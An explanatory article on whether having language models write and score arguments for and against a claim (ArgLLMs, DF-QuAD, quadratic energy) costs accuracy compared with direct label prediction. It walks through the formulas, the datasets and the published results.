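# Does making a language model reason through explicit arguments cost accuracy compared with predicting labels directly?

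## Two ways for a language model to classify a claim

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a statement is true or false. Some versions allow a third label, uncertain, for statements on which the available information is conflicting or insufficient. Researchers have used large language models, which learn many facts in training, for this task, with possible applications in health care, finance and scientific discovery.

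A language model can classify a claim by direct prediction or by argument-mediated prediction. In direct prediction, the model outputs the label itself, with or without free-form reasoning first. In argument-mediated prediction, the model writes arguments for and against the claim and scores them, and a fixed formula computes the label from the scores. This leaves a record from which anyone can recompute the label, but it may classify fewer claims correctly. The published evidence on accuracy is easy to misread because studies differ in which of the compared systems had any training and in what the systems had to do in the test.

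### One claim on both routes

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArgLLMs, argument pipelines that work by prompting alone, using the example claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". In that example, a model asked for a label directly answers only "False". Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, produces a short passage about the available historical records and also ends with "False". Chain-of-thought still counts as direct prediction because the model picks the label after reading its own passage, and no rule ties the label to what the passage contains.

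In the argument route, the model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then scores each. The supporting argument, that Kepler's works were once controversial, gets 0.85. The attacking argument, which cites the lack of precise historical records, gets 0.70. A formula called DF-QuAD combines these scores with a starting score for the claim to give 0.75. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the verdict is True.

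Both arguments are weak. Controversy doesn't show that there was a ban, and missing records would count against any answer. The method is attractive because a reader can see such weaknesses at a glance. Working the formula backwards gives the claim a starting score of roughly 0.7, so it was above the threshold before either argument counted. Some versions of the pipeline therefore fix the starting score at a neutral 0.5, which makes the label depend only on the arguments.

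The claim, its arguments and the links between them form an argument graph, technically called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). It is "bipolar" because a link can be a support or an attack, and "quantitative" because every argument has a base score, a number from 0 to 1 for how strong the argument is before its supporters and attackers are considered. A formula called a gradual semantics then calculates each argument's final strength, which takes them into account. In the usual procedure, described in *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026), a paper on a web application built on ArgLLMs, each argument starts at its base score, and the formula updates it according to the strength of its supporters and attackers. This last step is deterministic and uses no language model, so the same graph always gives the same verdict.

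The scores matter more when there are more arguments. In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three small models wrote arguments about a claim on college attendance in the United States, and a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, scored them. Two of the arguments scored 0.05 and had little effect on the result. The claim's final score was 0.837, so it was labelled True, which was correct. When GPT-4o mini reasoned about the same claim in free text, it went back and forth before answering False. The researchers chose this claim as an illustration, and a single claim can't show which method is more accurate.

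The direct route has so far involved only prompting, but it can also involve training. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful source here, as the only study that trains both routes on the same claims. It includes three versions of the direct route, all using Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. The prompted version instructs the model to reply with a single word, True, False or Uncertain, and a reply with no valid label counts as Uncertain.

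Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on examples paired with correct outputs. In the SFT version, the examples are 1,000 claims with their labels. The model is trained only to output the label, without giving reasons.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it a correct output to copy. The model produces an answer, a program assigns the answer a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others in its group. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than older methods.

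In the direct GRPO version, the model samples four answers for each claim. A correct label earns 100 points, and a wrong or unreadable one loses 100. If three of the four are right, the group average is 50, so each right answer scores 50 above the average and the wrong one scores 150 below it. Training then pushes the model away from the wrong answer. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the comparison provides no training signal.

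### Why the argument route might cost accuracy

A model trained on labels is optimised for exactly what the test measures, which is why, according to Freedman and colleagues, the direct versions in the 2026 study were bound to be hard to beat. A mediated model has to express what it has learned in a few sentences, each with a single score, and some of it may not fit. For instance, a vague association between a phrase and a well-known hoax can change a direct answer, but it would make a weak argument and can enter the graph only by slightly changing a score. The formula then combines the scores in one fixed way, whether or not that way suits the claim.

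However, a model that has to write the case against a claim may bring up a fact that a one-word answer would have left out. Training can also adapt the argument writer and the scorer to the formula, as it does in inference-time argumentation (ITA), the method of the 2026 study. So it is reasonable to expect a loss of accuracy, but measurements are needed to confirm it.

A recent experiment with a related design shows one way a fixed rule can lose accuracy. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several procedures the same evidence on 300 claims. A single nine-billion-parameter model, acting as judge, was right on 186 of them. In another procedure, which the researchers call a Tribunal, two model roles propose quoted findings, an auditing model checks each quotation, and ordinary code derives the verdict from the findings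 that pass. The Tribunal was right on 153 to 164 claims, depending on which models filled its roles.

The Tribunal fell short because it abstained on almost half of the claims. It was usually right when it did decide, and using its verdict where it reached one and the judge's verdict elsewhere got 195 claims right. Asking the judge five times and taking the majority did about as well, with 196, at a similar cost. The Tribunal has no base scores and no gradual semantics, so these figures do not measure how much accuracy DF-QuAD loses. They do show that a rule can discard correct answers even when its inputs are sound.

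People accept this risk to get a verdict that follows from its stated reasons and that users can correct, which the direct route cannot offer. As Freedman and colleagues argued in 2024, a chain-of-thought answer is not guaranteed to follow from its steps, and a user who disputes a step has no reliable way to correct the result. In an argument graph, the user can lower a score or add an argument, and the formula recomputes the verdict.

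### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Most published comparisons test an argument pipeline against a model that answers directly, with neither trained for the task. The 2024 ArgLLM study does this with seven main models and three prompting baselines. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds a tournament in which a judging model compares each supporting argument with each attacking one, and tests the result against direct prompting, chain-of-thought and ArgLLMs. Someone without labelled data can learn from such experiments whether the argument structure reduces accuracy, but the experiments don't show how either system would compare with a model fine-tuned on labels.

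Comparisons of the two methods also need to account for model size. In one set-up, Wadhwa and colleagues use a model with 70 billion parameters to judge arguments that a smaller model wrote. If this pipeline beats the smaller model answering alone, the larger judge may be the reason. The fair comparison is with the larger model answering alone. Ng and colleagues include that baseline, using GPT-4o mini both to score the arguments in their system and to answer alone.

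Testing whether explicit arguments reduce accuracy requires comparing two trained methods, at least for anyone who has labels to train on. When both methods start from the same model and learn from the same labelled claims, any remaining difference in accuracy comes mostly from the method. Only the 2026 ITA study makes this comparison, and the match is imperfect because some versions of its scorer learned from arguments written by GPT-5, a much stronger model.

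Comparisons between a trained system and an untrained one are the most misleading. If a trained argument system beats a prompted model, the gain may come from the arguments or from the training, and we can't separate the two effects from the score alone. The same problem arises when a fine-tuned classifier beats an untrained argument pipeline.

*Debating Truth* gives a feel for how much training alone can change. In *Debating Truth* (2025), language models debate a claim and a moderator model decides; the researchers fine-tuned the moderator on synthetic debates about 3,068 claims. Pavlíček and colleagues summarise the effect: without training the moderator falls back on neutral verdicts even when the evidence is decisive, and the fine-tuning corrects this. The debate format stayed the same, so the improvement is due to the training. (The moderator names the label itself, so for all its arguments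 this system belongs to direct prediction.)

### The test claims

Three of the recurring datasets come from the 2024 ArgLLM study. Freedman and colleagues used language models to rewrite question-answer pairs from existing datasets as standalone statements, then checked the results by hand. TruthfulClaim tests resistance to common misconceptions. Judging the claims in StrategyClaim takes several steps of inference from general knowledge. MedClaim draws on medical board examinations and, unlike the others, supplies background information that the model is to take as true. The main experiments use 500 claims from each dataset, half true and half false, so guessing scores about 50 percent.

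For three-way tests, Freedman and colleagues in 2026 combined 500 true and false claims from StrategyClaim with 250 uncertain claims from DEBATunE, a collection of debate topics. They call the combined set of 750 TFU Evaluation Claims. One of the uncertain claims is that robotics in manufacturing leads to better product quality. Claims like this may differ in kind from those in StrategyClaim, and a model might get part of its score by telling the two kinds apart.

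*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is closer to a fact-checker's daily work. It contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, annotators added questions with answers from the web and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence (which includes cherry-picking). About 60 percent of the claims are refuted, because journalists tend to investigate false or misleading statements.

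That imbalance makes plain accuracy a poor measure. In the 100-claim sample used in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, removes this advantage by giving every class equal weight. The ITA study reports balanced accuracy for AVeriTeC. On its version of the data, always answering "False" gives a plain accuracy of 68 percent and a balanced accuracy of one third.

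AVeriTeC scores from different studies are also hard to compare because the tests differ. Schlichtkrull and his co-authors intended systems to retrieve evidence from the web, and retrieval changes the scores a great deal. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reports results on 500 AVeriTeC claims with all four verdicts. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, was 52.0 percent accurate without evidence and 76.4 percent accurate in a pipeline that searched the web for documents older than the claim. GPT-4o went from 53.2 to 74.6 percent with web search, though its search had no date limit and often turned up the published fact-check. Without evidence, both models did worse than answering "refuted" for every claim, which would have scored 61 percent.

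The ITA study uses AVeriTeC with three labels and no retrieval, so the model has to answer from memory. Freedman and colleagues relabelled "conflicting evidence" claims as Uncertain and dropped those with not enough evidence, which left 1,746 claims: 334 True, 1,190 False and 222 Uncertain. Other experiments keep only the true and false claims and supply retrieved passages, which makes the task easier, so scores from the two kinds of test can't be compared directly. For example, a balanced accuracy of 0.45 is well above chance on the three-way test but below chance on a two-way test.

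## How arguments and scores are turned into a label

After the model has written and scored its arguments, the rest of the argument route is arithmetic. Freedman and colleagues use the DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) formula for the main experiments in both of their studies. Rago, Toni and colleagues designed it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016) for software that helps people choose between options in complicated decisions. It removed the sudden jumps in an option's strength that an earlier formula, QuAD, could produce.

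### DF-QuAD step by step

*On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) describes the two parts of such formulas. An aggregation function combines the strengths of all the supporters and attackers into one number, and an influence function uses that number to adjust the base score.

Suppose a claim has supporters with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. DF-QuAD combines them into a single supporting force S:

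S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

The attackers combine in the same way into an attacking force A, and a side with no arguments has a force of 0. If each strength were the probability that its argument is sound, and the arguments were independent, S would be the probability that at least one supporter is sound. Adding an argument can therefore never weaken its own side, and a side's force can never exceed 1.

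Arguments from a language model are often not independent. If the model makes the same point twice in different words and each version scores 0.6, their combined force is 0.84 instead of 0.6. The formula doesn't correct for this because it uses only the scores.

The second part takes the difference d = S − A and the claim's base score t:

- if d is positive, final strength = t + (1 − t)d
- if d is negative, final strength = t + td

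A positive d raises the claim's score from its base score t by a fraction d of the distance to 1, and a negative d lowers it by a fraction |d| of the distance to 0. If the two sides are equal, the claim keeps its base score.

Take a claim with a base score of 0.5, two supporters at 0.8 and 0.5, and two attackers at 0.6 and 0.3:

- S = 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.90
- A = 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72
- d = 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18
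- final strength = 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.18) = 0.59

In a graph with more layers, the same calculation starts at the outermost arguments and works inward. Suppose a rebuttal with strength 0.5 attacks the attacker whose strength is 0.6. That attacker falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the attacking force drops to 0.51, and the claim rises to about 0.70. The 2024 ArgLLM study includes two-layer graphs like this, while ITA uses only one layer. In graphs with loops, the repeated updates may never settle, so *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) allows a final strength to be undefined. The graphs in both of Freedman and colleagues' studies are trees, which have no loops.

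### From a final strength to a verdict

When a claim starts at 0.5, the cut-off in a two-way test, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5d, whichever side is ahead. The verdict then depends only on the sign of d. In the simplest ArgLLM graph, with one supporter and one attacker, the verdict follows the argument with the higher score.

Studies differ in how they label a tie, where a claim's final score is exactly 0.5. In the ArgLLM study, Freedman and colleagues label a claim True only if its score is above 0.5, so a tie counts as False. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, label a tie True. The difference could matter because a model that scores arguments in round percentages may well give both sides the same score.

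The three-way version in the ITA study labels a claim False if its final score is 1/3 or below, True if it is 2/3 or above, and Uncertain in between. Every claim starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.5 + 0.5d, so the label is Uncertain when d is strictly between −1/3 and 1/3. The worked example, with d = 0.18, is True in a two-way test and Uncertain in a three-way one.

This rule is very sensitive to one-sided graphs. If the model writes one supporting argument and none against the claim, d equals that argument's score. A score of 0.35 then makes the claim True, even though 0.35 is low for an argument.

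A fairly modest attack can rule out True. A True verdict needs S − A to be at least 1/3, and S can't exceed 1, so A can't exceed 2/3. One attacker at 0.7 therefore blocks True, regardless of the number or strength of the supporters. Two attackers also block it if each scores above about 0.42, as do five if each scores above about 0.20. Supporters can block False in the same way. A graph with many arguments on both sides therefore gets a firm verdict only if the scorer gives low scores to almost all the arguments on the losing side.

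### Quadratic energy, the main alternative

The best-known alternative to DF-QuAD in this literature is the quadratic energy formula. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Potyka, 2018) explains it in terms of physical forces. Supporters push an argument's strength towards 1, attackers push it towards 0, and the base score pulls it back towards its starting value. The final strength is the point where these forces balance.

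The "energy" E is the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths. A second function, h, converts it into a fraction between 0 and 1:

h(E) = E² / (1 + E²)

The final strength is t + (1 − t)h(E) if E is positive and t − t·h(E) if E is negative. In the worked example, E = 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4 and h(E) is about 0.14, so the claim has a final strength of 0.57, close to DF-QuAD's 0.59.

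Quadratic energy differs from DF-QuAD in two ways. It adds strengths, so one side's total has no upper limit and a third or fourth good argument adds as much to E as the first. It also squares E, which shrinks small differences between the sides. With the claim at 0.5 and the cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3, a firm verdict requires h(E) to reach 1/3, which happens when E is about 0.71 in either direction. A single argument therefore needs a score of about 0.71 to produce a firm verdict, roughly twice what DF-QuAD requires.

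The table gives the final strength and the three-way verdict for five small graphs, each with the claim starting at 0.5.

| Supporters | Attackers | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.59, Uncertain | 0.57, Uncertain |
| 0.35 | none | 0.68, True | 0.55, Uncertain |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.19, False | 0.37, Uncertain |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.52, Uncertain | 0.52, Uncertain |
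| five at 0.5 | two at 0.5 | 0.61, Uncertain | 0.85, True |

The third graph comes from Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*. One confident argument about mass job losses attacks the claim that AI's effect on employment remains uncertain, and two tentative arguments about new kinds of work support it. They use the example to show how widely the existing formulas' scores can differ on the same simple graph. Under the ITA cut-offs, the difference is large enough to change the label.

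They also object to quadratic energy because it depends only on the difference between the two sums. If every argument scores 1, two attackers against no supporters lower a neutral claim to 0.1, and so do 102 attackers against 100 supporters, although the second debate is almost evenly split. They propose scaling the difference by the total strength on both sides. One version of the revised formula puts a neutral claim with seven attackers and five supporters, all scoring 1, at 0.45, which would be Uncertain. This seems more sensible for three-way claim verification, where the Uncertain label is meant for conflicting information. DF-QuAD gives 0.5 in all these cases except the one with no supporters, because a single argument scoring 1 already brings its side to the maximum.

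The choice of formula matters less in a two-way test. With one argument on each side and the claim starting at 0.5, the side with the higher score wins under both formulas.

### Where DF-QuAD loses information

The ITA study includes a baseline in which every argument scores 0.5, to test whether the shape of the graph is enough for a good prediction. Each argument then contributes a factor of one half, so with n supporters and m attackers:

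d = (½)ᵐ − (½)ⁿ

The verdict depends only on how many arguments each side has. If each side has at least two, both terms are at most 0.25 and neither is zero, so d stays below 0.25 in size and the verdict is always Uncertain. Even eight supporters against two attackers bring the claim to only 0.62. A firm verdict is possible only if one side has no arguments, or if one side has a single argument and the other has at least three. The baseline therefore tests little more than whether the model gave one side no arguments or only one.

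High scores cause a different loss. Two supporters at 0.9 have a combined force of 0.99, and two attackers at 0.8 have a combined force of 0.96. The supporters are clearly stronger, but the difference d is only 0.03, so the claim's final score is 0.515. Potyka calls this saturation. At the extreme, one argument at full strength makes all the others on its side irrelevant.

More arguments make saturation worse. If each supporting argument scores 0.9 and each attacking argument scores 0.8, d is 0.1 with one argument on each side, 0.03 with two and 0.007 with three. So as the model generates more arguments of the same quality, the claim's score moves closer to 0.5, even though the supporting arguments are consistently better. Under quadratic energy, the difference E grows instead, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, though squaring keeps its effect small.

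Saturation does little harm to two-way verdicts as long as no score is exactly 1, because the better side keeps a small lead, which is enough to decide the verdict. The three-way test requires a lead of 1/3, so many claims become Uncertain when scores saturate.

The final strength also doesn't distinguish weak or missing arguments from strong arguments that conflict. A claim ends at 0.5 if it has one supporter and one attacker both at 0.1, if both are at 0.95, or if the model found no arguments at all. A reader can tell these cases apart from the graph, but all three get the same label. The ITA study partly avoids this problem because it dropped the AVeriTeC claims without enough evidence.

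### Why saturation also weakens the training signal

ITA uses the DF-QuAD formula in training as well as in prediction. Training compares a claim's final strength with a target of 1 for True, 0 for False or 0.5 for Uncertain, then passes the error back through the formula to the scorer. The error's effect on each score depends on how much the final strength changes when that score changes slightly (the derivative).

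With the claim at 0.5, the derivative for supporter i is:

0.5 × the product of (1 − sⱼ) over all the *other* supporters

The expression for an attacker is the same, but with a minus sign and the other attackers' scores in place of the other supporters'. A supporter's derivative is 0.5 if there are no other supporters, 0.05 if there is one other with a score of 0.9, and 0.0005 if there are three others with that score. In a saturated graph, the scores that most need correcting therefore receive the weakest signal.

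The design of the scorer adds to the effect. Its last step is a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 and flattens out near both ends. Its own derivative is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), and multiplying this by the expression above gives a simple result:

0.5 × sᵢ × (1 − S)

The signal reaching the scorer shrinks as its side's combined force approaches 1, in proportion to the remaining distance. It is 0.125 for a lone supporter at 0.5, but only 0.0045, about 28 times smaller, for each of two supporters at 0.9.

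Small derivatives may not slow learning, because Freedman and colleagues train the scorer with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. AdamW can compensate when the gradients are small for every claim. It can't fully restore the balance between claims when only some graphs are saturated, because the scorer still learns more from the unsaturated ones.

Quadratic energy avoids this problem, and its derivative depends only on E and has the same size for every argument on both sides. In the graph with supporters at 0.9 and attackers at 0.8, the derivative is about 0.18 for each argument, compared with 0.05 for the supporters and 0.10 for the attackers under DF-QuAD. But when the two sides are exactly balanced, the derivative is zero, so the scorer gets no correction from a True claim. Under DF-QuAD, it still gets one unless the scores are saturated.

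One irregularity in DF-QuAD does not affect ITA. Potyka points out that the formula's derivative is discontinuous where the two sides balance. The claim's strength changes by 1 − t per unit of d above that point and by t per unit below it. These rates are equal at t = 0.5, so the discontinuity disappears.

The same derivatives are also used as explanations. Gradient-based attribution, one of the methods in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026), measures an argument's influence by how sensitive the claim's strength is to a small change in that argument's base score. This can mislead under saturation, because one supporter can make another look unimportant. In the graph with two supporters at 0.9 and two attackers at 0.8, each supporter has a derivative of only 0.05. Removing one supporter lowers the claim's strength from 0.515 to 0.47, but removing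 both lowers it to 0.02.

### When the claim does not start at 0.5

Some pipelines use a model to set the claim's base score. In the ArgLLM study, Freedman and colleagues do this by asking the model how confident it is that the claim is correct, with the same wording as in one of their direct-prediction baselines. The formula therefore starts from a direct prediction, which the arguments then adjust.

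How far they have to move it follows from the formula. If t is below 0.5, the claim reaches the two-way cut-off when t + (1 − t)d = 0.5. Solving for d gives the lead that the supporters need:

d = (0.5 − t) / (1 − t)

If a claim starts at a score t above 0.5, the attacking arguments must outscore the supporting ones by (t − 0.5)/t to bring it down to the 0.5 cut-off. The Kepler claim started at roughly 0.7, so the attacking argument needed a lead of about 0.29, but it scored 0.15 lower than the supporting argument.

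An example from Han and colleagues, whose system predicts the outcomes of debates, illustrates the condition. The motion was that competitive sports should accept performance-enhancing drugs, and the claim was that the side in favour would gain more audience support, which it did. A separate model gave the claim a base score of 0.385, so the supporting arguments needed a lead of 0.115/0.615, or about 0.19.

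The graph contained two rebuttals to arguments against the claim. They raised the claim's final score from 0.4918, which would have been labelled False, to 0.5261, which was correctly labelled True. From these scores, the supporters' lead works out to about 0.17 without the rebuttals and 0.23 with them, and a True label required 0.19. (Han and colleagues use a variant of DF-QuAD that multiplies each argument's strength by a weight for its link, but this last step is unchanged.) If the claim had started at 0.5, it would have been labelled True with or without the rebuttals.

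Under quadratic energy, a claim that starts below 0.5 reaches 0.5 when E is at least the square root of 1 − 2t. For t = 0.385 this is about 0.48, so one unopposed supporter at 0.5 would be enough to lift the claim past 0.5.

Under both formulas, enough contrary arguments can overturn the verdict implied by a claim's starting score. Potyka and Booth call this property open-mindedness in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*. Under DF-QuAD, the lead that contrary arguments need never exceeds 0.5, even for a claim that starts at 0 or 1.

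A lead of 0.5 is hard to get when both sides are well argued, though, because the weaker side's combined force can be at most 0.5. If that side has two equally strong arguments, neither can score above about 0.29. In the saturated graph with supporters at 0.9 and attackers at 0.8, the lead of 0.03 can lift a claim to the cut-off only if the claim started at about 0.485 or higher. A claim that started lower gets the same two-way verdict as it would from the model's initial confidence alone.

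## Untrained argument pipelines compared with prompting

The first broad comparison of untrained argument pipelines with prompting is the 2024 ArgLLM study, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. Freedman and colleagues tested seven main models on 500 claims from each of three datasets and added the larger GPT-4o on MedClaim alone, for a total of 22 model-dataset pairs. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the accuracies are out of date. The gaps between methods are still informative because similar gaps appear in later studies with newer models.

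### The 2024 results

Three of the methods predict the label directly. The first prompts the model to say whether the claim is true or false. The second prompts it for a confidence from 0 to 100 and counts anything above 50 as True. The third uses chain of thought: the model reasons in writing, then reads its reasoning in a fresh context before giving a final answer.

The argument pipeline has four versions. Each uses either one layer, with one supporter and one attacker, or two layers, with six arguments in all. The claim starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it. The table averages the published accuracies over the 22 pairings.

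| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 68.9% |
| Direct question | 67.3% |
| Arguments, estimated claim score, one layer | 66.7% |
| Confidence from 0 to 100 | 66.4% |
| Arguments, estimated claim score, two layers | 66.0% |
| Arguments, neutral claim score, two layers | 62.2% |
| Arguments, neutral claim score, one layer | 61.0% |

Freedman and colleagues call the performance of ArgLLMs "comparable" to that of the baselines and conclude that the explanations do not compromise accuracy. That is fair for the versions with an estimated claim score, which trail chain-of-thought by two or three points, but not for the neutral versions, which trail chain-of-thought by seven or eight points and a plain question by five or six.

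At least one argument version beats all three baselines in only 6 of the 22 pairings, and just one of those wins uses a neutral claim score (Gemma 7B on StrategyClaim, at 59 percent against 58). Five of the six wins are by two points or less. An accuracy near 70 percent measured on 500 claims has a sampling error of about two points, so most of these wins could be due to chance.

Four of the six also come from Mistral and Mixtral, the two models that Freedman and colleagues used to choose the prompts for every method. The baselines went through the same selection, but a pipeline with separate prompts for writing and scoring arguments may gain more from such tuning than a single question does.

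The neutral version loses more accuracy with stronger models. Mistral, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 answered MedClaim directly with 52 to 55 percent accuracy, barely above chance, and lost one to five points when they had to use a one-layer graph. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o scored 67, 74 and 85 percent directly and lost 11 or 12 points each. A model near chance has little accuracy to lose, so results from weak models can understate how much the argument route reduces accuracy.

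### The direct answer inside the graph

On MedClaim, GPT-4o scored 85 percent when asked directly and 74 percent with a one-layer graph whose claim started neutral. Starting the claim at the model's own confidence instead raised accuracy to 83 percent.

The arguments contributed little to this result. The baseline that used GPT-4o's confidence alone already scored 82 percent, and the pipeline starts from that kind of estimate. Across the study, the arguments also added almost nothing to average accuracy. One-layer graphs with an estimated claim score average 66.7 percent, against 66.4 for the confidence baseline, and the two are within a point of each other in 15 of the 22 pairings. The individual verdicts may still have differed, since the arguments could have corrected some and spoiled as many others.

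A later experiment tests this more sharply, although its purpose was different. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, asked how best to obtain the base scores of the arguments. The original ArgLLM simply asks the model how confident it is that an argument makes a compelling case. Zhou and colleagues compared this with three methods that generate ten samples and measure how far they agree:

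- Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.
- Eccentricity measures how far the samples lie from their common centre, using a second model's judgements of which samples imply which.
- LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) compares how strongly the samples imply or contradict one another.

The experiments covered three models, three datasets and the four ArgLLM versions, for a total of 36 configurations. Asking the model directly gave the best accuracy in 25 of them and was never significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. LUQ came first in ten, including one tie. The sampling methods were at some disadvantage because their raw outputs had to be sorted into 20 equal-sized bins to produce scores between 0 and 1. They may also measure the wrong thing, since a model can consistently produce the same weak argument.

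The weak methods are useful as a control. When semantic entropy supplied the argument scores for Gemma 2 on TruthfulClaim, one-layer graphs with a neutral starting score for the claim were right 51.6 percent of the time, which is about chance. Estimating the claim's starting score by prompting raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, slightly above the 73.2 percent that the pipeline reached with sensible argument scores and almost the same as the 74 percent that Gemma 2's confidence alone reached in the 2024 study. So a pipeline can display arguments, scores and a calculation, and reach a respectable accuracy, even when the argument scores carry almost no information about whether the claim is true.

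Better argument scores can raise accuracy a little, and worse ones can lower it by more. GPT-4o mini's confidence alone reached 79 percent on TruthfulClaim in the 2024 study. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, its one-layer graphs with an estimated claim score reached 81.6 percent when the model scored its own arguments, but 72.2 percent with eccentricity.

Zhou and colleagues also fixed a flaw in the original prompt, which told the model to give an argument only if there was some chance that the claim was true, even when the argument was meant to attack the claim. The model might therefore have produced no attack on claims it rated as false. For attacks, the corrected prompt refers instead to the chance that the claim is false. GPT-4o mini's accuracy changed by at most about two points in each of the twelve settings that the two studies share, and did not always rise, so the flaw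 does not seem to explain much of the neutral version's losses.

They also checked whether final strengths behave like probabilities, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). Assigning 0.5 to every claim would give a score of 0.25. When the models scored their own arguments, GPT-4o mini beat that in every setting, with a best score of 0.135. Gemma 2 scored between 0.297 and 0.353 on MedClaim, worse than the constant 0.5, so a final strength of 0.9 can't be read as a 90 percent chance that the claim is true.

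### More models and a stronger scorer

In MArgE, Ng and colleagues have each of the three small models write up to three arguments about the claim. GPT-4o mini then rates every argument on a seven-step scale, and a fixed table converts the ratings into scores from 0.05 to 0.95. In some runs, GPT-4o mini also rates the claim itself, from true to false, to set the claim's starting score.

The results below are for one-layer graphs. Each vote is a majority vote of either the three small models answering alone or three separate argument pipelines, one for each model.

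| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of the small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| Vote of separate pipelines, neutral claim | 68.3% | 66.1% | 56.8% |
| MArgE, neutral claim | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Vote of separate pipelines, rated claim | 82.3% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| MArgE, rated claim | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |

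The separate pipelines use the same small models, argument-writing method and scorer as MArgE, so comparing them with MArgE isolates the effect of putting all the arguments into one graph, which adds 1.2 to 3.4 points. Having GPT-4o mini rate the claim adds far more, 13.3 points on average across all the versions Ng and colleagues tested.

Without that rating, MArgE falls 9 to 18 points short of GPT-4o mini answering alone, even though GPT-4o mini scores every argument. The formula helps explain why. Ng and colleagues tell two of the small models to write mostly supporting arguments for claims they classify as true, so a shared error can produce a one-sided graph. The scorer can give those arguments low scores, but it can't turn them into counter-arguments. If nine arguments support a false claim and each gets the lowest score, 0.05, their combined strength is still 0.37, which is enough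 to raise a neutral claim to 0.68 and label it True. If GPT-4o mini rates the claim false and gives it a starting score of 0.05, the same arguments raise it only to 0.40.

When the claim is rated, MArgE beats GPT-4o mini alone by 3.5 points on TruthfulClaim and 0.3 on StrategyClaim, but trails it by 4.5 on MedClaim. Adding a second layer of arguments raises the StrategyClaim lead to 1.0 and cuts the MedClaim deficit to 2.7. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models lack the medical knowledge needed for the arguments. The gain on TruthfulClaim is probably real, since MArgE's results there varied little over three runs. However, it is hard to attribute the full gain to the graph, because MArgE also uses three additional models.

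This accuracy also takes a lot of computation. In versions with two small models, scoring a one-layer graph took roughly 4,000 input tokens (word fragments) per claim, and a two-layer graph took about 12,000 to 13,000. Most of this is repetition, because each argument gets its own prompt. Ng and colleagues estimate that scoring several arguments at once would save about 70 percent, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.

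Two of their side experiments are relevant to the formula. One merged arguments with similar meanings, which should correct for double counting, but it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. The other replaced DF-QuAD with quadratic energy. The results barely changed with a neutral claim, but with a rated claim, quadratic energy did worse in every test, by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

A likely reason is that DF-QuAD saturates, which keeps the claim's final score close to its starting score. For example, suppose GPT-4o mini rates a claim as probably false, at 0.25, and the claim has six supporters and three attackers that all score 0.65. Under DF-QuAD, both sides are close to their maximum strength and differ by only 0.04, so the claim ends at 0.28, still False. Under quadratic energy, the three extra supporters raise it to 0.84. If the small models are often wrong together, a formula that gives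 less weight to how many of them agree will be more accurate, because it relies more on the stronger model's direct answer.

A stronger model's opinion can also influence the verdict when it compares arguments. Wadhwa and colleagues report that ART, their tournament method, outperforms all its baselines, including ArgLLM, on the same three datasets, and that it does substantially better with a 70-billion-parameter judge than when a model judges its own arguments. Their main experiments use one argument on each side, so the judge only decides which of the two is more persuasive. In their medical example, both arguments start with equal scores, and the judge's choice moves them to 0.7 and 0.4 and changes the verdict from False to True. For a judge that knows the medicine, choosing between a case for the claim and a case against it is much like judging the claim directly.

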